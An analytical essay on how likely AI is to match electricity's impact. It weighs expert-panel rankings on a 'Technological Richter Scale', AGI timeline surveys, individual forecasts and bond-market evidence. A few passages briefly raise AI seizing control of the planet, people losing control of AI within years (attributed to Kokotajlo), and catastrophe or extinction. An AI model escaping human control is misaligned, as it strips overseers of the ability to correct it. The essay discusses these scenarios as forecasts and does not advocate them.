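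The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate group of experts, answered a shorter version of the questions in February and early March 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, and forecast GDP growth of 3.0% in 2050, compared with 2.5%. Because the two surveys asked different people, the gap may not reflect a change in opinion. But the panel's economists also forecast higher growth under rapid progress, 4.0% compared with 3.5%, which makes it less likely that the main survey's forecasts are too high only because of who answered it.

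## Surveys that rank AI against past technologies

AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 gave an average 70% chance that by 2040 AI will be at electricity's level or higher on a ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Superforecasters gave about 66%. Both figures are sums of probabilities reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). But electricity's level includes inventions of very different importance, so the experts' answers are consistent with any chance from 35% to 70% that AI will at least equal electricity itself.

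### The Technological Richter Scale

Nate Silver, an American statistician known for his election forecasts, proposed the ranking in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. He modeled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each level stands for ten times the impact of the level below, and higher levels are rarer, with about ten inventions at level 6 for every one at level 7.

The lowest four levels range from a passing thought to an invention that somebody pays for. The table lists the other six, with Silver's examples and those the institute used when it turned the scale into a survey question.

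| Level | Kind of technology | Silver's examples | The survey's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Important in its category | A leading brand of windshield wipers | The same |
| 6 | Technology of the year | Post-it notes, the video recorder | The video recorder |
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards, social media | The same |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity, cars, the internet | Electricity, cars |
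| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons | Agriculture, the wheel, the industrial revolution |
| 10 | Start of a new epoch | AI taking control of the planet from humans | The rise of humans |

Neither list includes railroads. Silver's definitions, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, don't mention the industrial revolution either. The institute added it at level 9, one level above electricity. Railroads would fit most naturally at level 8 with the car, but someone who counts them as part of the industrial revolution could put them at level 9. The survey is therefore better evidence about electricity than about railroads.

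### Who sits on the panel

The institute, which studies forecasting methods, has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

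The institute wanted to survey the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, people who had written top-rated conference papers, economists who study the technology, staff at companies that had built large models or raised a lot of money, and researchers at policy institutes. Invited experts could recommend others. Of the roughly 4,000 people on the full list, 280 (7%) had completed a survey.

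People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who answered and 14% of those invited. The institute defined this group broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Employees of the leading AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and their main results hardly changed.

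Experts receive about $167 per survey, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Each survey has five or six questions, so that is seven to nine minutes per question. The economists who forecast growth rates for Karger and colleagues spent about eight hours on their forecasts.

For the ranking, the institute asked each person for the probability that AI would have each level of "net impact on human society", from 5 to 10, at the end of 2040. These probabilities had to add up to 100%.

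### How the panel ranked AI

The institute asked the question in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth, nine months later. The table gives average probabilities.

| Group and date | Level 8 | Levels 9 and 10 | Level 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, summer 2025 | 31% | 32% | 63% |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | 35% | 35% | 70% |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 34% | 31.5% | 65.5% |
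| Public, summer 2025 | 21% | 22% | 43% |

In 2026 the experts assigned 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, a total of 35% for the top two levels. The public again ranked AI lower than the experts did.

Some of the change between the surveys could be because different people answered, so the Forecasting Research Institute also compared the answers of people who took both. Among them, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. If each level is a factor of ten, the superforecasters' rise of 0.39 means they now expect about two and a half times as much impact as before. The gap between the superforecasters and the experts fell by about half.

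The share of these experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8, which 43% of them chose in 2026.

Individual answers moved much more than the averages. In nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The rise in the experts' average is probably still real, because with changes that scattered, chance would typically move the average of about 200 people by only about 0.06 of a level.

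The 2026 ranking appears to be the panel's latest. The next survey was about catastrophes, cybercrime and other dangers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The one after that was about possible benefits, which the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes. These benefits include a ten-year rise in life expectancy, which would matter a great deal to someone ranking technologies but would mostly not show up in productivity figures.

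### Why members gave high or low rankings

In their written explanations, many members who ranked AI highly argued that it was already at level 7 in 2025, because people were using it for programming, editing text and reading medical scans. They argued that even slow, steady progress would take it to level 8 by 2040. They also argued that AI differs from earlier inventions because it adds to human intelligence, may eventually exceed it, and can help improve itself.

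Those who ranked AI low mostly pointed to bottlenecks. One expert wrote that if world shipping grew dramatically, a blockage in the Suez or Panama Canal would cost much more than it does now. The economy, the expert added, probably has thousands of such bottlenecks, which will become visible only when everything around them speeds up. Others thought AI would spread no faster than earlier technologies. One pointed out that computers took about 25 years to change people's lives, and that the internet took 15 years to produce the World Wide Web and another 10 or 15 to have a wide effect.

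Economists have these same arguments about growth, and the economists on the panel did not stand out from the other experts. Murphy and colleagues compared the four kinds of expert on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. But the groups are small, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences.

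### Level 8 is wider than electricity

Silver uses decimals within each level, putting Post-it notes at 6.0 and the video recorder at 6.8 or 6.9. If each level represents a tenfold increase in impact, the most important inventions at level 8 have nearly ten times the impact of the least important ones at that level. AI could therefore reach level 8 and still matter much less than electricity.

This gives upper and lower limits for the chance that AI will at least equal electricity by 2040. For the experts, the chance is 70% if electricity is at the very bottom of level 8, and 35%, their total for levels 9 and 10, if it is at the very top. If electricity is in the middle, and the experts' 35% for level 8 is spread evenly across the level, the chance is 17.5% + 35% = 52.5%. The same calculation for superforecasters gives a range of about 32% to 66%, with a middle value of 49%.

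Silver doesn't give electricity a decimal score, but it probably belongs in the upper half of its level. When thezvi asked readers to choose between pairs of inventions, electricity easily beat cars and the internet, the other two examples at that level. The panel saw only whole levels, so some members may have taken level 8 to mean "about as important as electricity". Even on that reading, some of the 35% covers futures in which AI matters slightly less than electricity, so 70% is too high for "at least as important".

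The growth forecasts show how AI could reach level 8 and still fall short of electricity. The median forecasts of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues imply that faster TFP growth, from all causes, will have added about 4.8% to productivity by 2040. That is roughly half the 9.2% that Bakker and colleagues' estimate implies for electricity. On a logarithmic scale, half the impact is only 0.3 of a level lower, so if electricity is at 8.5, AI would be at 8.2.

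The higher levels are harder to reconcile with those forecasts. One full level above electricity would mean a productivity gain of 92%, but even under rapid AI progress the economists' medians imply only 32% by 2050. Yet the panel gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10 by 2040. Its members may be counting many effects besides productivity, or they may not take the factor of ten literally. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because about a quarter of participants changed their expected level by more than one full level in nine months, which on a literal reading means they changed their estimates of AI's impact more than tenfold.

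### What the judges are ranking

Seismologists can compare earthquakes because instruments record how far the ground moves. Silver doesn't say what quantity grows tenfold from one level to the next, so each judge has to choose one, such as output, hours saved, lives changed, or coverage in history books.

Judges can disagree widely about where a technology ranks. Silver put blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7, above the microwave oven at level 6. The blogger thezvi disagreed and polled readers, who overwhelmingly preferred various level 6 inventions to blockchain. He concluded that blockchain was a low 6 at best, and cited an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwaves had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time. Silver may have been influenced by how much attention blockchain was getting when he wrote. Judges could overrate AI for the same reason, since in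 2026 it gets far more attention than blockchain ever did.

Some panel members seem to have used a different scale. Many of those who expected little from AI placed it at level 5 or 6 and described it as an extension of the internet. Silver puts the internet at level 8, but the institute had left the internet out of the examples, so these members had no reason to notice the conflict.

The order of the top levels also has little to do with measured growth. The institute put the industrial revolution one level above electricity, although British productivity grew more slowly during it than American productivity did during electrification. That order makes sense if the judges rank technologies by what they eventually led to, but to rank AI that way, they would need to know what happened after 2040.

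For an earlier ranking, The Atlantic's *The 50 Greatest Breakthroughs Since the Wheel*, 12 people ranked inventions. Ten of them put the printing press at or near the top, but the panel's views on which kinds of breakthrough matter varied much more. One panelist, the technology investor John Doerr, compared inventions in pairs and asked which he would miss more. This method favours technologies that people have come to depend on, even if their counterfactual contribution is small.

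The word "net" in the institute's question is also ambiguous. Silver's scale measures the size of an effect, whether good or bad, and he included nuclear weapons at level 9 because they could destroy humanity. But a panel member could have read "net impact" as benefits minus harms. The panel's views on the size of AI's effect don't always match its views on whether the effect will be good. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive (69.8% versus 57.5%), but they ranked AI slightly lower.

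Catastrophes affect the comparison with electricity only slightly. According to thezvi, Silver thought AI at level 10 was equally likely to turn out well or badly. If the panel's experts agree, about 5.5 percentage points of their 70% represent disasters, which would not count as an electricity-sized gain in productivity.

Silver's claim about rarity suggests a much lower starting probability than the panel's. If each level is ten times rarer than the one below, only about one in ten technologies that reach level 7 will also reach level 8 or higher. Moving from 10% to 70% would take strong evidence, about 21 times as likely if AI will reach level 8 or higher as if it won't. But AI is far from a typical level 7 invention. Most of those, such as credit cards, have one main use, while AI already has uses in most industries. Silver also offers the ten-to-one ratio as an analogy with earthquakes,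 not as a count of real inventions.

### When a panel's opinion decides the answer

On most questions, the institute will check the forecasts against published data. To reward accuracy where no data exist, it plans to ask the panel to estimate the true value when the forecasts come due, or to score each member's forecast against the other members' answers. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier research in which such group estimates proved accurate.

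This approach led to a dispute over a different question in the first survey. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. One of them, commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, drew a comparison with an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

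The two numbers can differ in either direction. Suppose a panel member sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%. Another member, who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would give almost the same answer, 25%, despite seeing no chance of rapid progress.

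The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its announcement to report that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose rapid progress. For a later question, about AI that outperforms professionals at almost all non-physical work, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree such AI exists. The answers still depend on the panel's opinion, but they are real probabilities.

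This dispute does not affect the ranking. The institute asked for probabilities directly and noted that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective". It offered prizes for thoughtful explanations rather than accurate answers. Nobody will therefore be able to score the 70% estimate for accuracy, and members face no penalty for exaggerating.

The panel's record on other questions is therefore the only guide to its accuracy, and so far its members seem to have underestimated what AI can do. In the eighth survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, double the record when the survey opened. Murphy and colleagues also report that the experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament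 significantly underestimated AI progress up to 2025. Even if the panel has underestimated AI's abilities, it may not have underestimated AI's effect on society.

### From 2040 to 2100

The panel's ranking is for the end of 2040, 60 years before the date in Garfinkel's question and 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. In 1900, 18 years after Edison's first New York power station opened, judges who considered only what electricity had done so far would have ranked it well below level 8. If AI spreads at a similar pace, much of its effect will come after 2040.

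The 2040 figure is a minimum for 2100 only if people do not later lower their opinion of AI. They might, as historians did with the railroads after Fogel's work. Judges in 2040 could be too impressed by a technology that has been in the news for two decades, or another invention could later make AI look less important. Governments could also restrict AI so heavily that it never has the effects people expected.

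Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI has matched electricity by 2040, which is close to the middle values for both groups. Suppose also that later judges would reverse that verdict in 10% of cases, and that AI would catch up by 2100 in 30% of the cases where it had fallen short. The probability for 2100 is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. If the chance for 2040 is 70%, the same assumptions give 72% for 2100. The extra 60 years add less here because there are fewer cases in which AI still has to catch up.

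Someone who thinks AI's existing abilities are nearly enough may consider an even chance too low. When GPT-4 was among the best models, the blogger thezvi argued that such models would eventually reach 8.0 without major improvements, as costs fell and people learned to use them. The blogger expected any substantial advance beyond the next generation of models to take AI to level 9, and probably to level 10 soon after. The panel's experts disagreed about the step to level 10, since they considered level 9 more than twice as likely as level 10 for 2040.

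## Forecasts to 2100 and what asset prices imply

Few people have published a probability that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2100. Garfinkel, one of the few, puts it at 50% to 75%. Many more have forecast something larger, such as a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Their probabilities can serve as a minimum for the electricity question if AI matches electricity in every future where it matches the industrial revolution. A well-known 2021 forecast puts the probability of the larger change at about two-thirds.

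### Karnofsky's two-thirds

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He weighed several methods, three of which give probabilities:

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
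| Biological anchors | Over 10% | 50% (by 2055) | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The biological anchors method estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. The semi-informative priors method uses only how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded, so it doesn't take into account how good AI is.

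The three figures for 2100 average 57%, so Karnofsky in effect gave the lowest one less weight. That seems reasonable, because the method behind it ignores what AI can already do, which is the most useful evidence, and there is far more of that evidence now than in 2021. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced many of the reports he relied on. Outside experts reviewed most of the main reports, and some reviewers disagreed on significant points.

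Karnofsky's two-thirds includes some futures in which AI would not raise productivity as much as electricity did. AI that arrived in 2095 would have little time to affect output by 2100. About 17 percentage points of his estimate fall between 2060 and 2100, or roughly 4 points in the 2090s if the chance is spread evenly. AI could also cause a catastrophe, which would transform the world but lower output. If we exclude arrivals in the 2090s and assume that one in ten of the remaining futures is a catastrophe, the minimum falls to (67% − 4%) × 0.9, or about 57%.

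That figure leaves out futures in which AI matches electricity without becoming transformative. If AI has a 30% chance of matching electricity in the third of futures without transformative AI, this adds 10 points and brings the total back to about 67%.

Karnofsky later told Patel, in *History's most important century*, that developing the right kind of AI this century looked "reasonably likely". He has since joined Anthropic, which gives him a professional stake in the subject. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* covers his work there. AI researchers, whose answers he drew on, have moved their forecasts earlier.

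### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it does better than 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

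The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

AGI by this definition could exist for years without much economic effect. If it cost five times as much as a person, few firms would use it for ordinary work. But if that cost fell by 22% a year, the rate at which Aghion and Bunel expected computing to get cheaper, it would match human wages in about six and a half years. The definition also leaves out physical work, and governments could prevent AI from practising law or medicine even if it did both well.

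By Acemoglu's formula, however, AI that needed almost no human labour would match electricity by taking over only about 16% of the economy. If AGI arrives by 2065, firms will have at least 35 years to reach that share. If AGI arrives at any point this century, the chance that its effect matches electricity's should therefore be high, perhaps 90%. Most of the remaining probability comes from late arrival, legal limits and catastrophe.

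An older survey shows how much the wording of a question can change forecasts of AI's abilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

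| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 forecasts of when machines will be able to do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, though they should be close together because an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. Someone who used only the question about tasks would conclude that machines will probably be able to do all human work by 2100, but the question about occupations would lead to the opposite conclusion.

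Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. The questions about occupations first asked participants to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have made the obstacles to automation easier to imagine. A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Participants asked for the probability that machines would do every task by certain years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach certain levels put it 17 years away.

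Both questions covered feasibility and excluded adoption. On a further question, which was closer to measuring impact, the median participant gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance that it would be 30 years after. With an even chance of such machines by 2047, this implies at least about a 40% chance of dramatically faster progress by 2077 (0.5 × 0.8).

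These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Participants expected solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics to be among the milestones that would take longest, and OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations concerns one of those problems. The survey is more useful as a record of how opinion changed. The forecast for machines doing every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

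### As important as electricity, and as slow

Some of the best-known critics of predictions about superintelligence also think AI will be transformative. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They use the word to reject the idea of AI as a separate species that acts largely on its own and may be far more intelligent than people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

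Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that AI would be transformative, "perhaps on the scale of electricity" or the various industrial revolutions. He expects it to change mental work as earlier technologies changed mechanical work, but over decades, because so many things have to go right before a more capable model becomes useful throughout an economy.

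Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly the technology improves. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They don't see this bottleneck as permanent, and take it as a reason to ask whether trials could be faster.

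Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence against research speeding up dramatically in 2027, but much weaker evidence about 2060. Kapoor and colleagues still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly.

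None of them gives a probability that AI will reach electricity's threshold, but their view is consistent with a high one. If the transformation takes 40 years from ChatGPT's release, it will be largely complete by 2062. Someone can therefore reject both superintelligence and explosive growth and still expect AI to match electricity well before 2100.

### Individual forecasts from 2026

Ege Erdil, who wrote about explosive growth with Tamay Besiroglu in 2023 and now works at Google DeepMind, expects much faster change. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median year for full automation is 2040. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems that improve it further, for many rounds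 without more chips.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts that chance above 50%. He thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, and that without a substantial slowdown people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years. Losing control would have a far larger effect than electricity did, but it might not raise human productivity at all, so his forecast supports a high ranking for AI more than a high productivity total.

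Erdil's forecast has moved earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later. They considered an intelligence explosion implausible but were already convinced that growth would be explosive, because many parts of the economy would change together, as they had in the industrial revolution. The dispute with Kokotajlo is mostly about the next few years, and both positions are consistent with AI mattering far more than electricity by 2100.

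Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told Wiblin (2026) that his median year for transformative AI was 2038. His definition was demanding. It required AI to be capable of taking over the world and to at least double the pace of scientific and technological progress. If TFP growth also doubled, from its recent 0.97% a year, the extra growth would add up to electricity's 9.2% in under ten years.

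Ord thinks a newly built superintelligence would take time to change the economy. He compares it with an exceptionally bright graduate who has never held a job. The AI might learn faster than anyone else, but it would still lack experience of how a particular company works and the trust that people build over years. He estimates that it could take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

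The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the same delay separately in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives an even chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034, and an even chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years of gaining that ability. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in them. Alexander expects AI to spread faster because it has so far.

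| Forecast | What AI can do | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 |
| Ord | Take over the world, and double the pace of science | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, as the panel defined it | Late 2050s |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | 2060 |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

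The experts gave a date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The panel's date is later because it accounts for the 20% chance, by the panel's estimate, that AGI does not.

Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how several forecasters moved their AGI dates even earlier in November 2026. Such changes matter less for a forecast to 2100 than they seem to. If someone already gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, moving the most likely date from 2050 to 2035 mainly affects how much time firms will have to adopt it. The probability for 2100 can't rise much unless the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive by then also falls.

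The individual forecasters are also unrepresentative, since people who expect AI to change little have less reason to publish dates. Those who doubt that it will reach even electricity's scale seldom give a number. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI "just a word guessing program". Even if that describes the mechanism correctly, it is weak evidence about the economic effect, because a program that guesses words can still save people time writing software or answering customers.

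Acemoglu provides a better argument for doubt because he estimated the size of AI's effect. At his rate of 0.07 percentage points a year, AI would add only about 5% to productivity between now and 2100, just over half of what electricity added. But his estimate covers only ten years and is based on the tools of 2023.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines them into a prediction that changes whenever participants update their answers. Its questions include when general AI, under a particular definition, will arrive and whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The forecasts respond quickly to news, but like the expert surveys, they concern what AI can do.

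A question about economic growth would be more relevant, but the answer would depend heavily on the threshold. Forecasters who put a 5% chance on growth above 30% in some year before 2100 could still put a 70% chance on AI matching electricity, which needs about 0.1 extra percentage points of growth a year. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, for example, saw almost no chance of growth above 10% a year, but their median TFP forecast was high enough for AI to match electricity.

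Participants have little incentive to be accurate on questions this far ahead, because most will not live to see the result. Betting real money only partly solves the problem, because a distant payoff is worth little now. At an interest rate of 4%, a contract that pays $1 in 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today. A trader who gives the event a 60% chance would pay 3.3 cents for it, and one who gives it a 40% chance would pay 2.2 cents. Few people would lock up money for 74 years over a difference of about a cent per contract.

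### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond investors have a stronger incentive to forecast well, because they stake trillions of dollars on their view of the coming decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI either to speed up growth greatly or to cause human extinction.

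People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now. If nearly everyone does this, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders. People who expect to be dead in 20 years have just as little reason to save. Ignoring uncertainty about growth, the standard relationship is

real interest rate = ρ + *p* + γ × *g*.

Here ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later simply because it is sooner, and *p* is the yearly chance of an event that would make savings worthless. The expected growth of consumption per person is *g*, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.

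Suppose impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and investors ignore the risk of extinction. If they expect 2% growth for the next 30 years, the real rate on a 30-year bond is 1% + 2% = 3%. If they are certain that growth will instead jump to 10% after 20 years, average growth over the 30 years is 4.7% and the rate is 5.7%. If they give the jump a 50% chance, the rate is about 4.1%. That is still more than a percentage point higher than without AI, a difference that would be easy to see in bond yields.

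In an earlier version of the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Whichever is right, the argument has almost no bearing on electricity's threshold. To add 9.2% by 2100, AI needs to contribute about 0.12 percentage points a year. If investors expected this, the real rate would rise by 0.12 points with γ at 1, or 0.24 points with γ at 2. Changes in inflation, government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide a difference that small. In addition, a 30-year bond sold in 2026 matures in 2056, so its price doesn't reflect what investors expect for the last 44 years of the century.

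### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula assumes that an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. That is plausible if growth means more of the same goods, since a third car is less useful than a first. If AI instead leads to new goods, such as a treatment that adds ten healthy years of life, people might want money in 2050 even more than they do now. They would then save more, and rates could stay low despite fast growth.

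Uncertainty could also lower interest rates. Someone who thinks AI may either make them rich or take their job has a reason to save in case of the bad outcome, even if their expected income is higher.

Competition for wealth could push interest rates up before transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI replaces workers, each household's share of the AI labour will depend on its wealth at that moment. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. If households thought this way, interest rates at ordinary levels would be even stronger evidence that they do not expect such AI soon.

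The historical evidence is mixed too. Several earlier studies, many using short-term rates, found a modest or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Chow and his co-authors compared medium-term rates across countries and found higher rates where people expected faster growth and where faster growth followed. Medium-term rates suit the question better, but none of the countries in the data faced growth of 10% or 30% a year from a new technology.

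### What bond yields did when new models came out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (July 2026 version), Andrews and Farboodi measured changes in interest rates, rather than their level, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously, yields on US government bonds should move around those dates, even though the bonds have no direct connection with AI.

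The yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation does not seem to fully explain the decline. The declines often began before the release, which is plausible because outside experts had early access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases by whether the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier or later around each one. The declines were statistically significant only for releases where the date moved earlier. Removing any one, two or three releases did not change the pattern, and neither did controlling for economic surprises and market volatility. These results make coincidence a less likely explanation, but 30 release dates is a small sample for a period with so much other news.

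The fall in interest rates is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, with γ at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which lowers interest rates by 2 × 0.049 = 0.098 points. Alternatively, investors might have reduced their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. That outcome could be extinction or a world so abundant that savings no longer matter.

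Yields could also fall for other reasons while expected growth rises. Gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares, leaving less for the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. Wealthy households also save a large share of their income, so demand for safe assets could rise if they gain most. Or investors might think AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

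Björkegren extended the method in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) and found that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the explanations based on who gains from AI, since open models may spread the benefits more widely. Because the two effects partly cancel out, the overall level of interest rates is an even poorer guide to what investors expect.

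We cannot add up the changes either. Thirty separate, permanent declines of 0.1 points would have lowered yields by 3 percentage points, and long-term American yields did not fall nearly that much between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Some of the declines overlapped, some may have faded after six weeks, and other forces pushed yields up.

By 2026, low interest rates were weaker evidence against transformative AI than they had seemed in 2023. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* that AI may lower the neutral rate, the real interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, for some years even if it raises growth in the long run. On that view, an investor could expect AI to matter as much as electricity and still buy long-term bonds at a low yield.

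Business investment suggests more optimism than bonds do. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 model by Wachter and Wachter in which large American technology companies' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies fast but highly uncertain GDP growth. Companies may also spend heavily because they fear falling behind rivals, in which case their investment would overstate the growth they expect.
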